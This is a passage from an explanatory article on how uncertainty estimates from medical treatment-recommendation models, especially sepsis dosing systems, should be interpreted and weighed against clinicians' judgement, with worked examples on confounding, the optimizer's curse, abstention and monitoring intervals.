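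Defenders of the split reply that a high correlation between the two estimates doesn't necessarily mean they have failed. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a theorem that valid estimates must correlate strongly on data where noisy cases are also the hard ones to learn. It favours testing whether the epistemic estimate follows the true aleatoric uncertainty instead. One model that had already been trained on other data failed this test badly, with a correlation of 0.985, while a model trained from scratch had 0.312.

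Because Wizgall and colleagues knew the true uncertainties, they could measure the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which averaged 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was close to that for an ensemble (0.36) and SNGP (0.46), but it was 1.00 for one tree-based method. Mucsányi co-wrote both papers, and the later one concludes that the problem is less severe than the earlier one reported. That conclusion depends on counting only the spread of plausible answers as epistemic. When the researchers also counted the model's own bias, the methods' two estimates were generally too strongly correlated. They tested only numerical outcomes, so the methods may still separate the two uncertainties less well for yes-or-no outcomes such as survival.

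*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises a 2023 mathematical critique of the entropy split, which found that the epistemic part is not largest under complete ignorance and changes when all predictions shift by the same amount. For example, the epistemic number is 0.020 when two models put the chance of recovery at 40% and 60%, but 0.032 when they put it at 10% and 30%, even though the models are 20 points apart each time. The common variance formula gives 0.01 in both cases.

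According to the 2026 paper, dividing the variance avoids these problems. It does avoid the problem with the shift, but it is less clear that it avoids the one with complete ignorance. In the earlier table of situations that can produce a 50% recovery rate, the epistemic part was 0.083 when every rate was equally plausible and 0.25 when the dose saved either everyone or no one.

With a small ensemble, the entropy split also may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose four of five models give a patient a 100% chance of survival and the fifth gives 90%. The aleatoric number is 0.065, about twice the epistemic number of 0.033, even though only one model predicts any randomness. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with *N* models, the two numbers cannot vary independently when the aleatoric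 one is below ln 2/*N*. With five models, this affects patients for whom the models agree on a probability above about 97% or below about 3%.

The researchers proved the exact boundary for yes-or-no outcomes, and simulations support it for outcomes with more categories. In their experiments with photographs, larger networks made more confident predictions, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Adding more models to the ensemble raised the share. So when a small ensemble makes a very confident prediction, a low epistemic number is weak evidence that the model has enough data.

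*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers should stop relying on the two labels because each now covers several distinct quantities. The paper treats the standard epistemic number as an estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data. In very simple simulations, where the calculations were exact, that estimate was often far off when the model had few records. The estimate depends on the model's predictions of future data, which are poor when records are few, so it can be least accurate where a doctor needs it most. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) also finds many competing definitions but tries to unify them in one framework.

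Some researchers have shown that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated under stricter conditions. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that an aleatoric estimate can match the real-world value, on average over all cases that receive the same prediction. The method learns from cases with several independent labels. Two radiologists can label the same X-ray, but a patient goes through a course of treatment only once, so a treatment recommender would have to count similar patients as repeats of one another. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model designed to separate the two. Its epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions, while its aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong ones and rose with the ambiguity of the input.

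An evaluator can test whether the aleatoric and epistemic numbers are separate by checking that each performs best on the task it should suit best. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) proposes this test. Christensen and colleagues' ensembles often failed it, because the aleatoric number was better than the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar images. The choice of task matters, since *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that the best method differs across common tests.

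For a treatment recommender, a more direct test is to randomly delete most of the records for one type of patient and retrain the system. The epistemic number for those patients should rise, and the aleatoric number should stay about the same. Valdettaro and Faisal ran this kind of test in their small-grid experiment, and the adapted 2021 method failed it.

### Would more information shrink the aleatoric number?

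Blattmann and colleagues claim that more records cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty "given a specific feature set". Measuring something new about the patient can reduce it, as *JUCAL* points out, but doctors may take "aleatoric" to mean that nothing more can be learned.

Suppose a model has the same input data for a group of patients, and half of them recover. A new blood test divides the patients into two equal groups, with recovery rates of 80% and 20%. The variance of the outcome within each group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, down from 0.25. Adding a million more records without the test would have left the variance at 0.25.

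The test may increase epistemic uncertainty at first. With 3,600 records, the standard error of the original 50% rate was under 1 percentage point. If only 50 of those patients had the new test, 25 in each group, the standard error of each group's rate would be 8 points. The test would explain some of the spread in outcomes, but the system would need more tested patients to estimate each group's rate precisely.

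Sometimes the hospital already has the missing information. A system like the AI Clinician ignores any recorded differences between patients in the same state. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system with 200 states, which were formed after giving more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatments and outcomes. This made patients within each state more alike in severity, treatment and mortality, without any new measurements. An evaluator should ask which recorded details the software discards before taking a high aleatoric number as a fact about the disease.

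Authors disagree about what to call the uncertainty from a missing test. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) counts whatever "better measurement" could shrink as epistemic, which would cover a missing test. Blattmann and colleagues take the inputs as fixed, which makes the uncertainty from a missing test aleatoric. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is clear only within a particular model. Its example is a coin toss, which is normally treated as chance but is largely predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state.

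The formulas used in practice also treat the inputs as fixed, so a missing test adds to the aleatoric number whichever definition the developers prefer. Blattmann and colleagues suggest that further review adds little when aleatoric uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low. That is reasonable if the model already uses all the information the hospital could obtain, but not if an informative test is available but hasn't been done.

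### Does the spread concern the outcome or the benefit?

Many medical models do not compare treatments. Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, distinguish prognostic models, which predict outcomes under the care patients receive, from comparative causal models, which estimate how the same patient would do on each drug. An uncertainty number from a prognostic model describes the spread of outcomes under usual care, and a wide spread does not show that the choice of treatment matters. Only comparative models could guide the choice of drug, and Scridon and colleagues found no validated evidence for using one that way in atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

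Even a perfect comparative model leaves a gap. Suppose half of patients survive on drug A and half survive on drug B. Two very different situations fit those figures:

| Patients who would survive | Drugs equivalent for everyone | Each drug saves a different half |
|---|---|---|
| On either drug | 50% | 0% |
| Only on A | 0% | 50% |
| Only on B | 0% | 50% |
| On neither | 50% | 0% |

The choice of drug makes no difference to anyone in the first situation, but determines whether each patient lives in the second. In both situations, each drug has a 50% survival rate and an outcome variance of 0.25. A randomised trial of any size couldn't distinguish the two situations, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome on both drugs.

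The data do set limits. If survival is *p*ᴀ on A and *p*ʙ on B, the share of patients who would survive only on A lies between

max(0, *p*ᴀ − *p*ʙ) and min(*p*ᴀ, 1 − *p*ʙ).

If 60% of patients survive on drug A and 50% on drug B, then between 10% and 50% would survive only on A, and between 0% and 40% only on B. Drug A is better on average, but it could be the wrong choice for up to 40% of patients.

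For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a symptom score, researchers use Makarov bounds. Let *F*ᴀ(*y*) be the share of patients who would score at most *y* on drug A, and *F*ʙ(*y*) the same for B. A patient who would score at most *y* on A and at least *y* − δ on B gains no more than δ from taking A instead of B. The share of such patients is at least *F*ᴀ(*y*) − *F*ʙ(*y* − δ), however the two scores are related. The largest such difference over all *y* is therefore a lower limit on the share who gain no more than δ. A similar argument gives an upper limit.

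Suppose scores on drugs A and B follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average benefit of A over B is zero, but the share of patients who would gain more than 10 points from A could be from 0% to about 62%. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) uses the predicted distribution of outcomes under each treatment to estimate such bounds for patients with particular characteristics.

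Once the survival rates are known, data from more patients of the same kind will not narrow the bounds, but a useful measurement can. Suppose a genetic marker divides the patients in the table into two equal groups. Survival in one group is 90% on A and 10% on B, and these rates are reversed in the other. At least 40% of all patients must then survive only on A and at least 40% only on B, so the drugs cannot be equivalent for every patient. An evaluator should ask the developer whether the number on the screen describes the outcome on one treatment or the difference between treatments. If it describes the difference, the screen should show a range instead.

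### What do both numbers leave out?

Both numbers can pass all the checks so far and still fail to reflect errors that every model in an ensemble shares. Wizgall and colleagues found that every method's epistemic number tracked the spread of plausible answers more closely than it tracked the expected error of the model's actual prediction, which includes the model's bias. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories.

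For treatment recommenders, the most dangerous shared error is hidden confounding: unrecorded reasons for past treatment choices that also affected outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical to the software, but half are severely ill in a way that doctors noticed and the records do not show. A vasopressor helps both groups, and doctors mostly give it to the severely ill:

| | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
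|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 50 | 42 (84%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| Severely ill | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| What the software learns from | 500 | 267 (53%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

The drug improves survival by 4 percentage points in mildly ill patients and by 20 in severely ill patients, but the software estimates that it lowers survival by 22 points. The standard error of that estimate is about 3 points. With 100,000 such patients, the standard error would be 0.3 points and epistemic uncertainty would almost disappear, but the estimate would still be wrong in both direction and size.

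Liu and colleagues found this bias in their sepsis system, which learned from 21,189 intensive-care stays. When the system grouped sicker and healthier patients into the same state, it favoured less treatment for all of them, because the healthier patients had received less and survived more often. Forming more uniform states reduced the bias but could not eliminate it. This works only if the records show the severity of illness that doctors were responding to.

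The researchers estimated uncertainty by retraining the system on 100 resampled versions of the data, a method they note cannot detect biases in the data themselves. The system rated 69.9% of clinicians' recorded doses as worse than its own recommendation with 99% confidence, or 64.0% when the researchers also rewarded short-term improvement. Some of those doses may well have been mistakes, but clinicians who knew more than the records show could have had good reasons for them, and the confidence level does not account for that possibility.

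In another of their results, the system estimated that giving every patient no vasopressor and as little fluid as possible would work about as well as what clinicians did, which is hard to believe for patients in septic shock. If a recommender rates withholding treatment this highly, an evaluator should suspect confounding, however low its estimated epistemic uncertainty is.

Hidden confounding can also inflate the aleatoric number, since unrecorded differences in severity make outcomes look more random. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) explains that, without further assumptions, it is generally impossible to tell how much of the spread comes from this source. The paper uses sensitivity analysis, which assumes a certain strength of confounding and calculates the range of treatment effects compatible with the data. One common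 measure of strength is how much an unrecorded factor could change the odds of receiving the treatment. In the example above, the odds are 81 times higher for the severely ill, so an analysis that allowed only for a doubling would be falsely reassuring. Doctors should know whether modest confounding is enough to reverse a recommendation, and they can't learn this from either uncertainty number.

Both numbers also depend on an assumption about later doses. A sepsis recommender calculates the value of a dose *a* for a patient in state *s* with the Bellman equation:

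*q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)]

The sum runs over the states *s*′ that the patient could be in four hours later, *P* is the probability of each, *r* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and *v*(*s*′) is the expected return from then on. Calculating *v*(*s*′) requires a policy, which is a rule for choosing every later dose. A recommender normally calculates it as if staff will follow its recommendations for the rest of the stay.

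The assumption about later doses can change which dose looks best. Suppose dose 1 leads to 60% survival if the software also chooses every later dose, but 50% if clinicians return to usual care. The figures for dose 2 are 57% and 55%. The software recommends dose 1, but dose 2 is better if the doctor intends to follow the software's advice only once. In Liu and colleagues' records, clinicians chose a dose the software considered acceptable only about 30% of the time, so it would be unwise to assume that they will follow its recommendations at every later step. The developer can instead calculate the value and the spread for the recommended dose followed by usual care, estimating usual care from the doses clinicians have given in each state.

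## When the model is ignorant: how much weight to give its recommendation

Under the 2021 rule, clinicians should not consider a recommendation "very valuable" when epistemic uncertainty is high, but the rule doesn't specify how much value is left. In the same paper, Festor and colleagues suggest that people can use the uncertainty estimate more flexibly, by weighing the recommendation against their own judgement or asking an expert. Statistics has a standard formula for this weighing. Its assumptions rarely hold exactly in a hospital, but it shows what the recommendation's weight depends on.

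### Weighing two estimates

Suppose a clinician and a model each estimate how many points better a patient would do on treatment A than on treatment B. Assume for now that both estimates are unbiased, which means right on average, and that their errors are independent. Let *C* be the variance of the clinician's error and *M* the variance of the model's. If the model gets weight *w* and the clinician gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined estimate is

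*w*²*M* + (1 − *w*)²*C*.

This is smallest when its slope, 2*wM* − 2(1 − *w*)*C*, is zero, which gives

*w* = *C*/(*C* + *M*).

The weight given to the model's recommendation is the clinician's error variance divided by the sum of the clinician's and the model's error variances. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses the same approach to combine two independent estimates of accuracy.

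Now say the clinician expects A to do 2 points worse than B, with a standard deviation of 4, while the model expects A to do 4 points better. The result depends on the model's own standard deviation:

| | Model's standard deviation is 2 | Model's standard deviation is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weight | 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 | 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2 |
| Combined estimate | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = +2.8 | 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8 |
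| Standard deviation of the combined estimate | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Chance that A is better | 94% | 41% |
| Choice | A | B |

The chances assume bell-shaped errors and no other information. The chance that A is better would be 31% based on the clinician's estimate alone. The choice switches from A to B when the model's standard deviation passes about 5.7. Even at 8, the recommendation has some value, because it turns a fairly clear preference for B into a close choice.

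Aleatoric uncertainty does not appear in the formula. The treatment with the better average is still the better choice whether patients' scores vary by 20 points or by 40. The variation matters only through the number of records the model needs. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2 takes 200 patients on each treatment if the standard deviation of patients' scores is 20 points, and 800 on each if it is 40. In both cases, a standard error of 2 gives the model a weight of 0.8.

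The epistemic number on a screen may not be the right value for *M*, the variance of the model's error in estimating the average difference between two treatments. A number that describes only one treatment would give the wrong weight. The 2021 formula would too, because it also counts disagreement about the spread of outcomes.

### When the doctor knows little too

The formula contradicts the 2021 rule when the clinician's estimate is even more uncertain than the model's. A clinician who has never seen such a patient might have a standard deviation of 16 rather than 4. The model, with a standard deviation of 8, then gets a weight of 256/(256 + 64) = 0.8, and the combined estimate is +2.8 again. If the clinician discards the recommendation because its epistemic uncertainty is high, the patient gets treatment B based on little more than a guess.

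The chance that A is better is only 65% in this case, compared with 94% when the doctor and the model were both better informed. The weight given to the model's recommendation depends on the ratio of their uncertainties, but the final choice is less secure when both uncertainties are large. So a doctor in this position should probably follow the model, but has more reason than usual to look for a third source of information.

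The main practical difficulty is that clinicians don't know their own standard deviation. They could ask themselves how many similar patients they have treated and how those patients did, but that gives a rough answer at best. A rule based on the model's standard deviation alone is much easier to follow. It is often about right for an experienced doctor whose patients are rare in the model's data, and most likely to mislead when the patient is unusual for doctors as well as for the model.

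### When both make the same mistake

The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. Suppose a misleading early trial persuaded doctors that treatment A works well, and they began giving it to patients who were likely to recover anyway. The trial would raise the clinician's estimate of A's benefit, and those patients' records would raise the model's. The two estimates may then agree closely even though neither is based on good evidence.

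If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight for the model becomes

*w* = (*C* − ρ√(*CM*))/(*C* + *M* − 2ρ√(*CM*)).

For the original clinician, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the weight of the less precise model from 0.2 to 0 and raises the weight of the more precise one from 0.8 to 1. In general, a model that is less precise than the clinician should get no weight once the correlation reaches the clinician's standard deviation divided by the model's.

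Adding a model's recommendation can make a clinician's estimate less accurate when both use the same information, even if that information is sound. Suppose a clinician averages a laboratory result and a bedside finding, each with an independent error of 4 points. The average has an error of 2.83 points. The model uses only the laboratory result. If the clinician treats the model as an independent source and gives it a third of the weight, the laboratory result is counted twice and the error rises to 2.98 points.

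Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and analyse when it outweighs the benefit of advice. If the overlap is small, even a clinician who double-counts does better with AI than without it. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, so its advice should be withheld until it becomes more capable. With large overlap, it is always better for either the clinician or the AI to decide alone. These results come from a mathematical model rather than from observing doctors, and they assume that people don't learn to correct the mistake.

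In a simulation in *Governed Human-AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (2026), combining several estimators helped less as their errors became more correlated. The simulation weighted each estimator by the inverse of its mean squared error, which extends the simple formula to many sources. With independent errors, the combination was 42.2% more accurate than the best single estimator. The gain shrank to 15.4% at a correlation of 0.4 and to 4.4% at 0.6. At 0.8, the combination was 4.8% worse than the best single estimator, but a combination using weights fitted to past data, which can account for the correlation, was still 1.7% better.

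It is hard to say how strongly clinicians' errors correlate with a model's in treatment decisions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found positively correlated errors when people and language models made the same forecasts. With one way of prompting the model, the correlation was 0.985, and adding the model's forecast did not improve on a recalibrated human forecast. A recommender that learns from patients' outcomes may share fewer errors with clinicians than a language model does, because language models learn largely from what people write. But the recommender still learns only from the outcomes of treatments that clinicians chose.

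### Why the best-looking dose tends to be overrated

A sepsis recommender proposes the dose with the highest of 25 estimates, and this selection breaks the other assumption, that the model's estimate is unbiased. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate should be expected to fall short of that estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first.

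In Smith and Winkler's illustration, reproduced in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 25 equally good doses, the highest would average almost 2. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, so the problem is worst when several doses are about equally good.

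Choosing the dose with the highest estimate favors rarely used doses because their estimates have the largest errors. Suppose 25 doses are equally good, but the estimates for 20 common doses have a standard error of 1 point and those for 5 rare doses have a standard error of 5. A rare dose will have the highest estimate almost nine times out of ten. On average, the dose with the highest estimate will look about 6 points better than it is.

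In a game, the software would correct this mistake by trying the overrated move and seeing it fail. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that a system learning only from records gets no such feedback. Through the Bellman equation, overrating a dose in one state can also make the software overrate every earlier dose that leads there. Liu and colleagues add that neural networks tend to overestimate doses that are rare or absent in the records. Their system keeps a separate value for each state and dose, so it cannot recommend a dose that nobody gave in that state, but it can still overrate one that a few patients received.

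The curse also affects estimates of how much a system would help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated assigning refugees to cities when no assignment could beat chance. The usual method, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under other choices, still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. Neither accurate, well-calibrated models nor separate data for choosing and evaluating assignments prevented this. The survival gain that Valdettaro and Faisal estimated for their sepsis policy may be inflated for the same reason.

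One remedy is to move each dose's estimate towards the average for all doses, and to move it further when the dose has few records. According to the 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler used this method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did a similar paper a year later. The weighting formula is the same as before, with the average dose in place of the clinician. Suppose the doses' true values have a standard deviation of 3. A rare dose with a standard error of 5 that looks 10 points better than average keeps 9/(9 + 25) of that lead, or 2.6 points. A common dose with a standard error of 1 that looks 4 points better keeps 9/(9 + 1), or 3.6 points, and becomes the recommendation.

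Another remedy is to restrict which treatments the system can recommend. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate clinicians' recorded doses and drew eight candidates from it for each decision. A second model, trained on outcomes, produced two estimates of each candidate's value. The system excluded candidates whose two estimates differed too much, unless that would have removed them all, and recommended the highest-valued of the rest. The researchers warn that this difference is only a rough signal, not a calibrated measure of epistemic uncertainty.

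On 500 MIMIC-III patients held out of training, the system's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians', on a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as +1. At a second hospital, the difference was 0.058 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Pei and colleagues also let the second model choose freely among all 25 doses. By one method of evaluation, this looked about as good as restricting it to doses clinicians tend to give, but the records provided much less evidence about the unrestricted policy. To evaluate a policy from past data, researchers weight each recorded dose by the ratio of the policy's probability of choosing it to the clinicians' probability, and they usually limit extreme ratios. Pei and colleagues had to limit 91.8% of the ratios when the choice was free, compared with 47% to 48% when it was restricted. Even the lower figure means that the system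 and the clinicians often behaved very differently. A system restricted to doses clinicians tend to give will also rarely discover a good one that they avoid.

### A sepsis system that offers several doses

A system can show the doctor which doses it has good reason to reject, instead of restricting the choice in advance. Liu and colleagues built one that sorts 30 dose combinations (five levels of fluid by six of vasopressor). It marks acceptable doses in green, rejected ones in red, and ones that never occurred in the data in blue, along a timeline of the patient's stay. In one patient state, the top recommendation was 500 to 960 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, but other doses were also acceptable.

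The system rejects a dose if a statistical test finds that its values across the 100 resampled versions of the records are lower than those of the top dose. When the top dose's value is very uncertain, many other doses are hard to distinguish from it, so the green range widens. The doctor can then use clinical judgement within that range without interpreting an uncertainty score.

The display may mark a dose green, or "acceptable", either because many records show that it is about as good as the top one or because there are too few records to reject it. Resampling can also understate the model's ignorance. If three patients received a dose and all had the same result, the resampled versions will mostly agree, and the estimate will look more certain than it should. Showing the number of records behind each dose would help with both problems, and the blue marking already does this for doses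 with no records.

The test may also reject too much. It compares 100 values for one dose with 100 values for the other and checks whether one set tends to be lower. If the two sets are equally spread out and their averages are one standard deviation apart, the test will almost certainly reject the dose with the lower average, although that dose has roughly a one in four chance of being better. This may partly explain why the system rejected most of the doses clinicians gave. A more useful cut-off would be the probability that a dose is worse by an amount that matters to patients.

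### Discount the advice or withhold it?

Doctors who learn that a recommendation has little evidence behind it can ask a colleague as well as discount it. If the colleague is as good as the original clinician and makes independent errors, the standard deviation of their combined estimate falls from 4 to 2.8, and the less precise model's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Colleagues who trained on the same evidence will help less, and a patient in septic shock can't wait long. Doctors can also fall back on a guideline, which works well where trials have settled the question, but the sepsis guideline leaves much of the dosing decision to the doctor.

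Developers can also have the system abstain, which means it withholds its recommendation and shows only the patient's data. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) treat high epistemic uncertainty as the signal to abstain, and want developers to set the threshold with clinicians. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* argues that predictions without evidence behind them have no practical use, and that clinicians should disregard them or the system should clearly mark or hide them "to prevent undue influence". Noisy predictions with good evidence behind them are still usable, according to the paper.

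The argument for abstention rests on a worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Once a specific dose is on the screen, a busy doctor may follow it despite a warning beside it. The counterargument is that abstention throws away information. In the worked example, using the model with a standard deviation of 8 still reduces the clinician's error variance by a fifth. When the clinician's estimate is less accurate than the model's, abstention withholds the better one.

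The weighting formula shows where each side is right. If a clinician actually gives the advice a weight of *u*, the error variance is *u*²*M* + (1 − *u*)²*C*. This equals *C*, the variance with no advice at all, when

*u* = 2*C*/(*C* + *M*),

which is twice the ideal weight. Hiding the advice is therefore better only if clinicians would give it more than twice the weight it deserves. For the model with a standard deviation of 8, the limit is 0.4. For one with a standard deviation of 16, it is 0.12, which a doctor could easily exceed. A model at least as precise as the clinician deserves a weight of 0.5 or more, so even complete deference to it does no harm on average. Correlated errors lower the limit for a model less precise than the clinician, and when the ideal weight is zero, any reliance on the model does harm.

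A sensible threshold for abstention depends on who uses the system and how much they tend to defer to it. A threshold that protects experienced specialists from a weak model could deprive a junior doctor on a night shift of the best estimate available.

### How well abstention works

The table shows three recent clinical models that became more accurate by withholding their least certain answers. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reads clinical notes about bone and joint problems. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* (2026) predicts genetic disease. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* classifies images from cameras inside the body, and its figures are for images of the digestive tract at a different resolution.

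| | Cases withheld | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on cases shown | Errors shown per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic notes | 27.7% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 28.5 → 11.3 |
| Genetic disease | 30% | 93.3% | at least 95% | 6.7 → 3.5 or fewer |
| Endoscopy | 75% | 68.3% | 85.2% | 31.7 → 3.7 |

Some of the drop in errors would occur even if the systems withheld answers at random. The orthopaedic system withheld 28% of its answers and 60% of its errors, which is clearly better than chance. The endoscopy system withheld 75% of its answers and 88% of its errors, a smaller improvement over chance. Its confident answers were mostly about normal images, so experts still had to find most of the abnormalities.

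Abstention also hid many correct answers. Of every 100 orthopaedic cases, the system withheld its answer in about 28, and 10 or 11 of those answers would have been correct. The genetic model withheld 30 of every 100 answers but was wrong in fewer than 7 of every 100 cases, so at least 23 of the withheld answers must have been correct.

These results also depend on how a system measures uncertainty. In the prostate cancer study by Blattmann and colleagues, using the ensemble's or the Bayesian network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty to decide which predictions to withhold would have hidden some of the better ones from clinicians.

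All three sets of figures in the table come from past cases. Researchers who use such figures to estimate the benefit to patients usually assume that doctors handle a withheld case as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and steroids.

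Everyone first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, 125 clinicians saw the AI's scores for all three causes. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers had mostly picked out as wrong. The results below cover only the treatment decisions for which the AI's score was one of those:

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
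|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is direct evidence of automation bias. Abstention removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many necessary ones as when they saw the wrong scores. This increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, although the overall difference between 62% and 55% was not.

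Clinicians in the abstention group had confirmed beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the scores still on the screen drew their attention to the other causes. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, but only 2 points higher among those who had, though the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

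The experiment favored abstention in that the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong score. Only about 11% of the scores they withheld were right. A real system would have to rely on its uncertainty estimate, so it would show some wrong scores and withhold more correct ones.

A sepsis recommender that abstained would withhold its entire dose recommendation rather than one of three scores, so doctors might react differently. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation study in which the AI showed either everything or nothing, and abstention did reduce the harm from wrong predictions there. But if some doctors took a blank screen to mean that the patient didn't need a vasopressor, abstention could delay treatment for patients in shock. A hospital should test for this before letting the recommender abstain.

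## When outcomes vary: how closely to watch the patient

The other reading rule from 2021 applies when the software has plenty of data on similar patients but their outcomes vary widely. Festor and colleagues advise clinicians to watch such patients carefully. They are right not to advise rejecting the recommendation, because even the best available treatment can fail often.

In the earlier example, half of 3,600 similar patients recovered on a dose. If another dose has a firmly established recovery rate of 45%, the first is clearly better on average, barring hidden confounding, but it still fails half of the patients who receive it. One more failure would lower its estimated recovery rate only from 50% to 49.99%, so a doctor who gave up on it after a bad result would be moving future patients to a worse dose. The patient it failed may still need something else, so high aleatoric uncertainty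 is a reason to have a next step ready.

Cardiologists are used to this situation. According to Scridon and colleagues, amiodarone has generally prevented atrial fibrillation from returning better than several other drugs, but no drug reliably prevents it in every patient. A doctor can be right to prescribe amiodarone and still expect atrial fibrillation to return in some patients.

### When an extra check is worth its cost

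Let *p* be the chance that a patient deteriorates before the next scheduled check, *H* the harm that staff would avoid by finding out earlier, and *c* the cost of an extra check. The extra check is worth doing when

*pH* > *c*.

Suppose early detection avoids 20 units of harm (*H*) and the burden of a check is equivalent to 1 unit (*c*). Checking a patient with a 20% chance of deteriorating avoids 4 units of harm on average, which outweighs the burden. At a 2% chance, a check avoids only 0.4 units, so the nurse's time is better spent elsewhere. The break-even point is *c*/*H*, or 5%.

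A similar calculation gives the best interval between regular checks. Suppose a patient has a chance λ of deteriorating in any hour, each hour of delay in noticing costs *h* units, and checks are *T* hours apart. On average a deterioration begins halfway between two checks and goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours. The total cost per hour is then

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2,

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*)).

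With *c* = 1 and *h* = 5, so that four hours of delay cost 20 units, the results are:

| Chance of deterioration per hour | Best interval | Approximate chance of deterioration before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625% | 8 hours | 5% |
| 2.5% | 4 hours | 10% |
| 10% | 2 hours | 20% |

A patient at four times the risk needs checks only twice as often. The formula assumes that harm grows steadily with delay, which is too optimistic for conditions that become irreversible at some point.

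Hospitals in practice set intervals from a score. The UK's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) combines breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs into one number, and a higher number calls for more frequent checks. Briggs, Kostakis and colleagues (2024), in *Safer and more efficient vital signs monitoring protocols*, note that these intervals rest on expert opinion with little evidence behind them. They used records of more than 400,000 admissions to two English hospital trusts to estimate the risk of a serious event (death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care) before the next check. They also timed nurses at work and found that a set of measurements takes about five minutes. The last two columns below follow from their figures for one trust's schedule:

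| NEWS score | Interval | Serious event before the next check | Checks per serious event | Nursing time per serious event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 hours | 0.02% | 5,000 | 420 hours |
| 5 | 4 hours | 0.67% | 150 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 1.19% | 84 | 7 hours |

An extra hour of nursing probably does far more good for patients with a score of 10 than for those with a score of 0. The comparison is rough because these patients were already receiving checks and treatment, which presumably prevented some events. Briggs and colleagues add that nurses and patients have important conversations during checks. They also cite a Danish trial of 1,346 low-risk patients that found no significant difference in outcomes between two and three checks a day.

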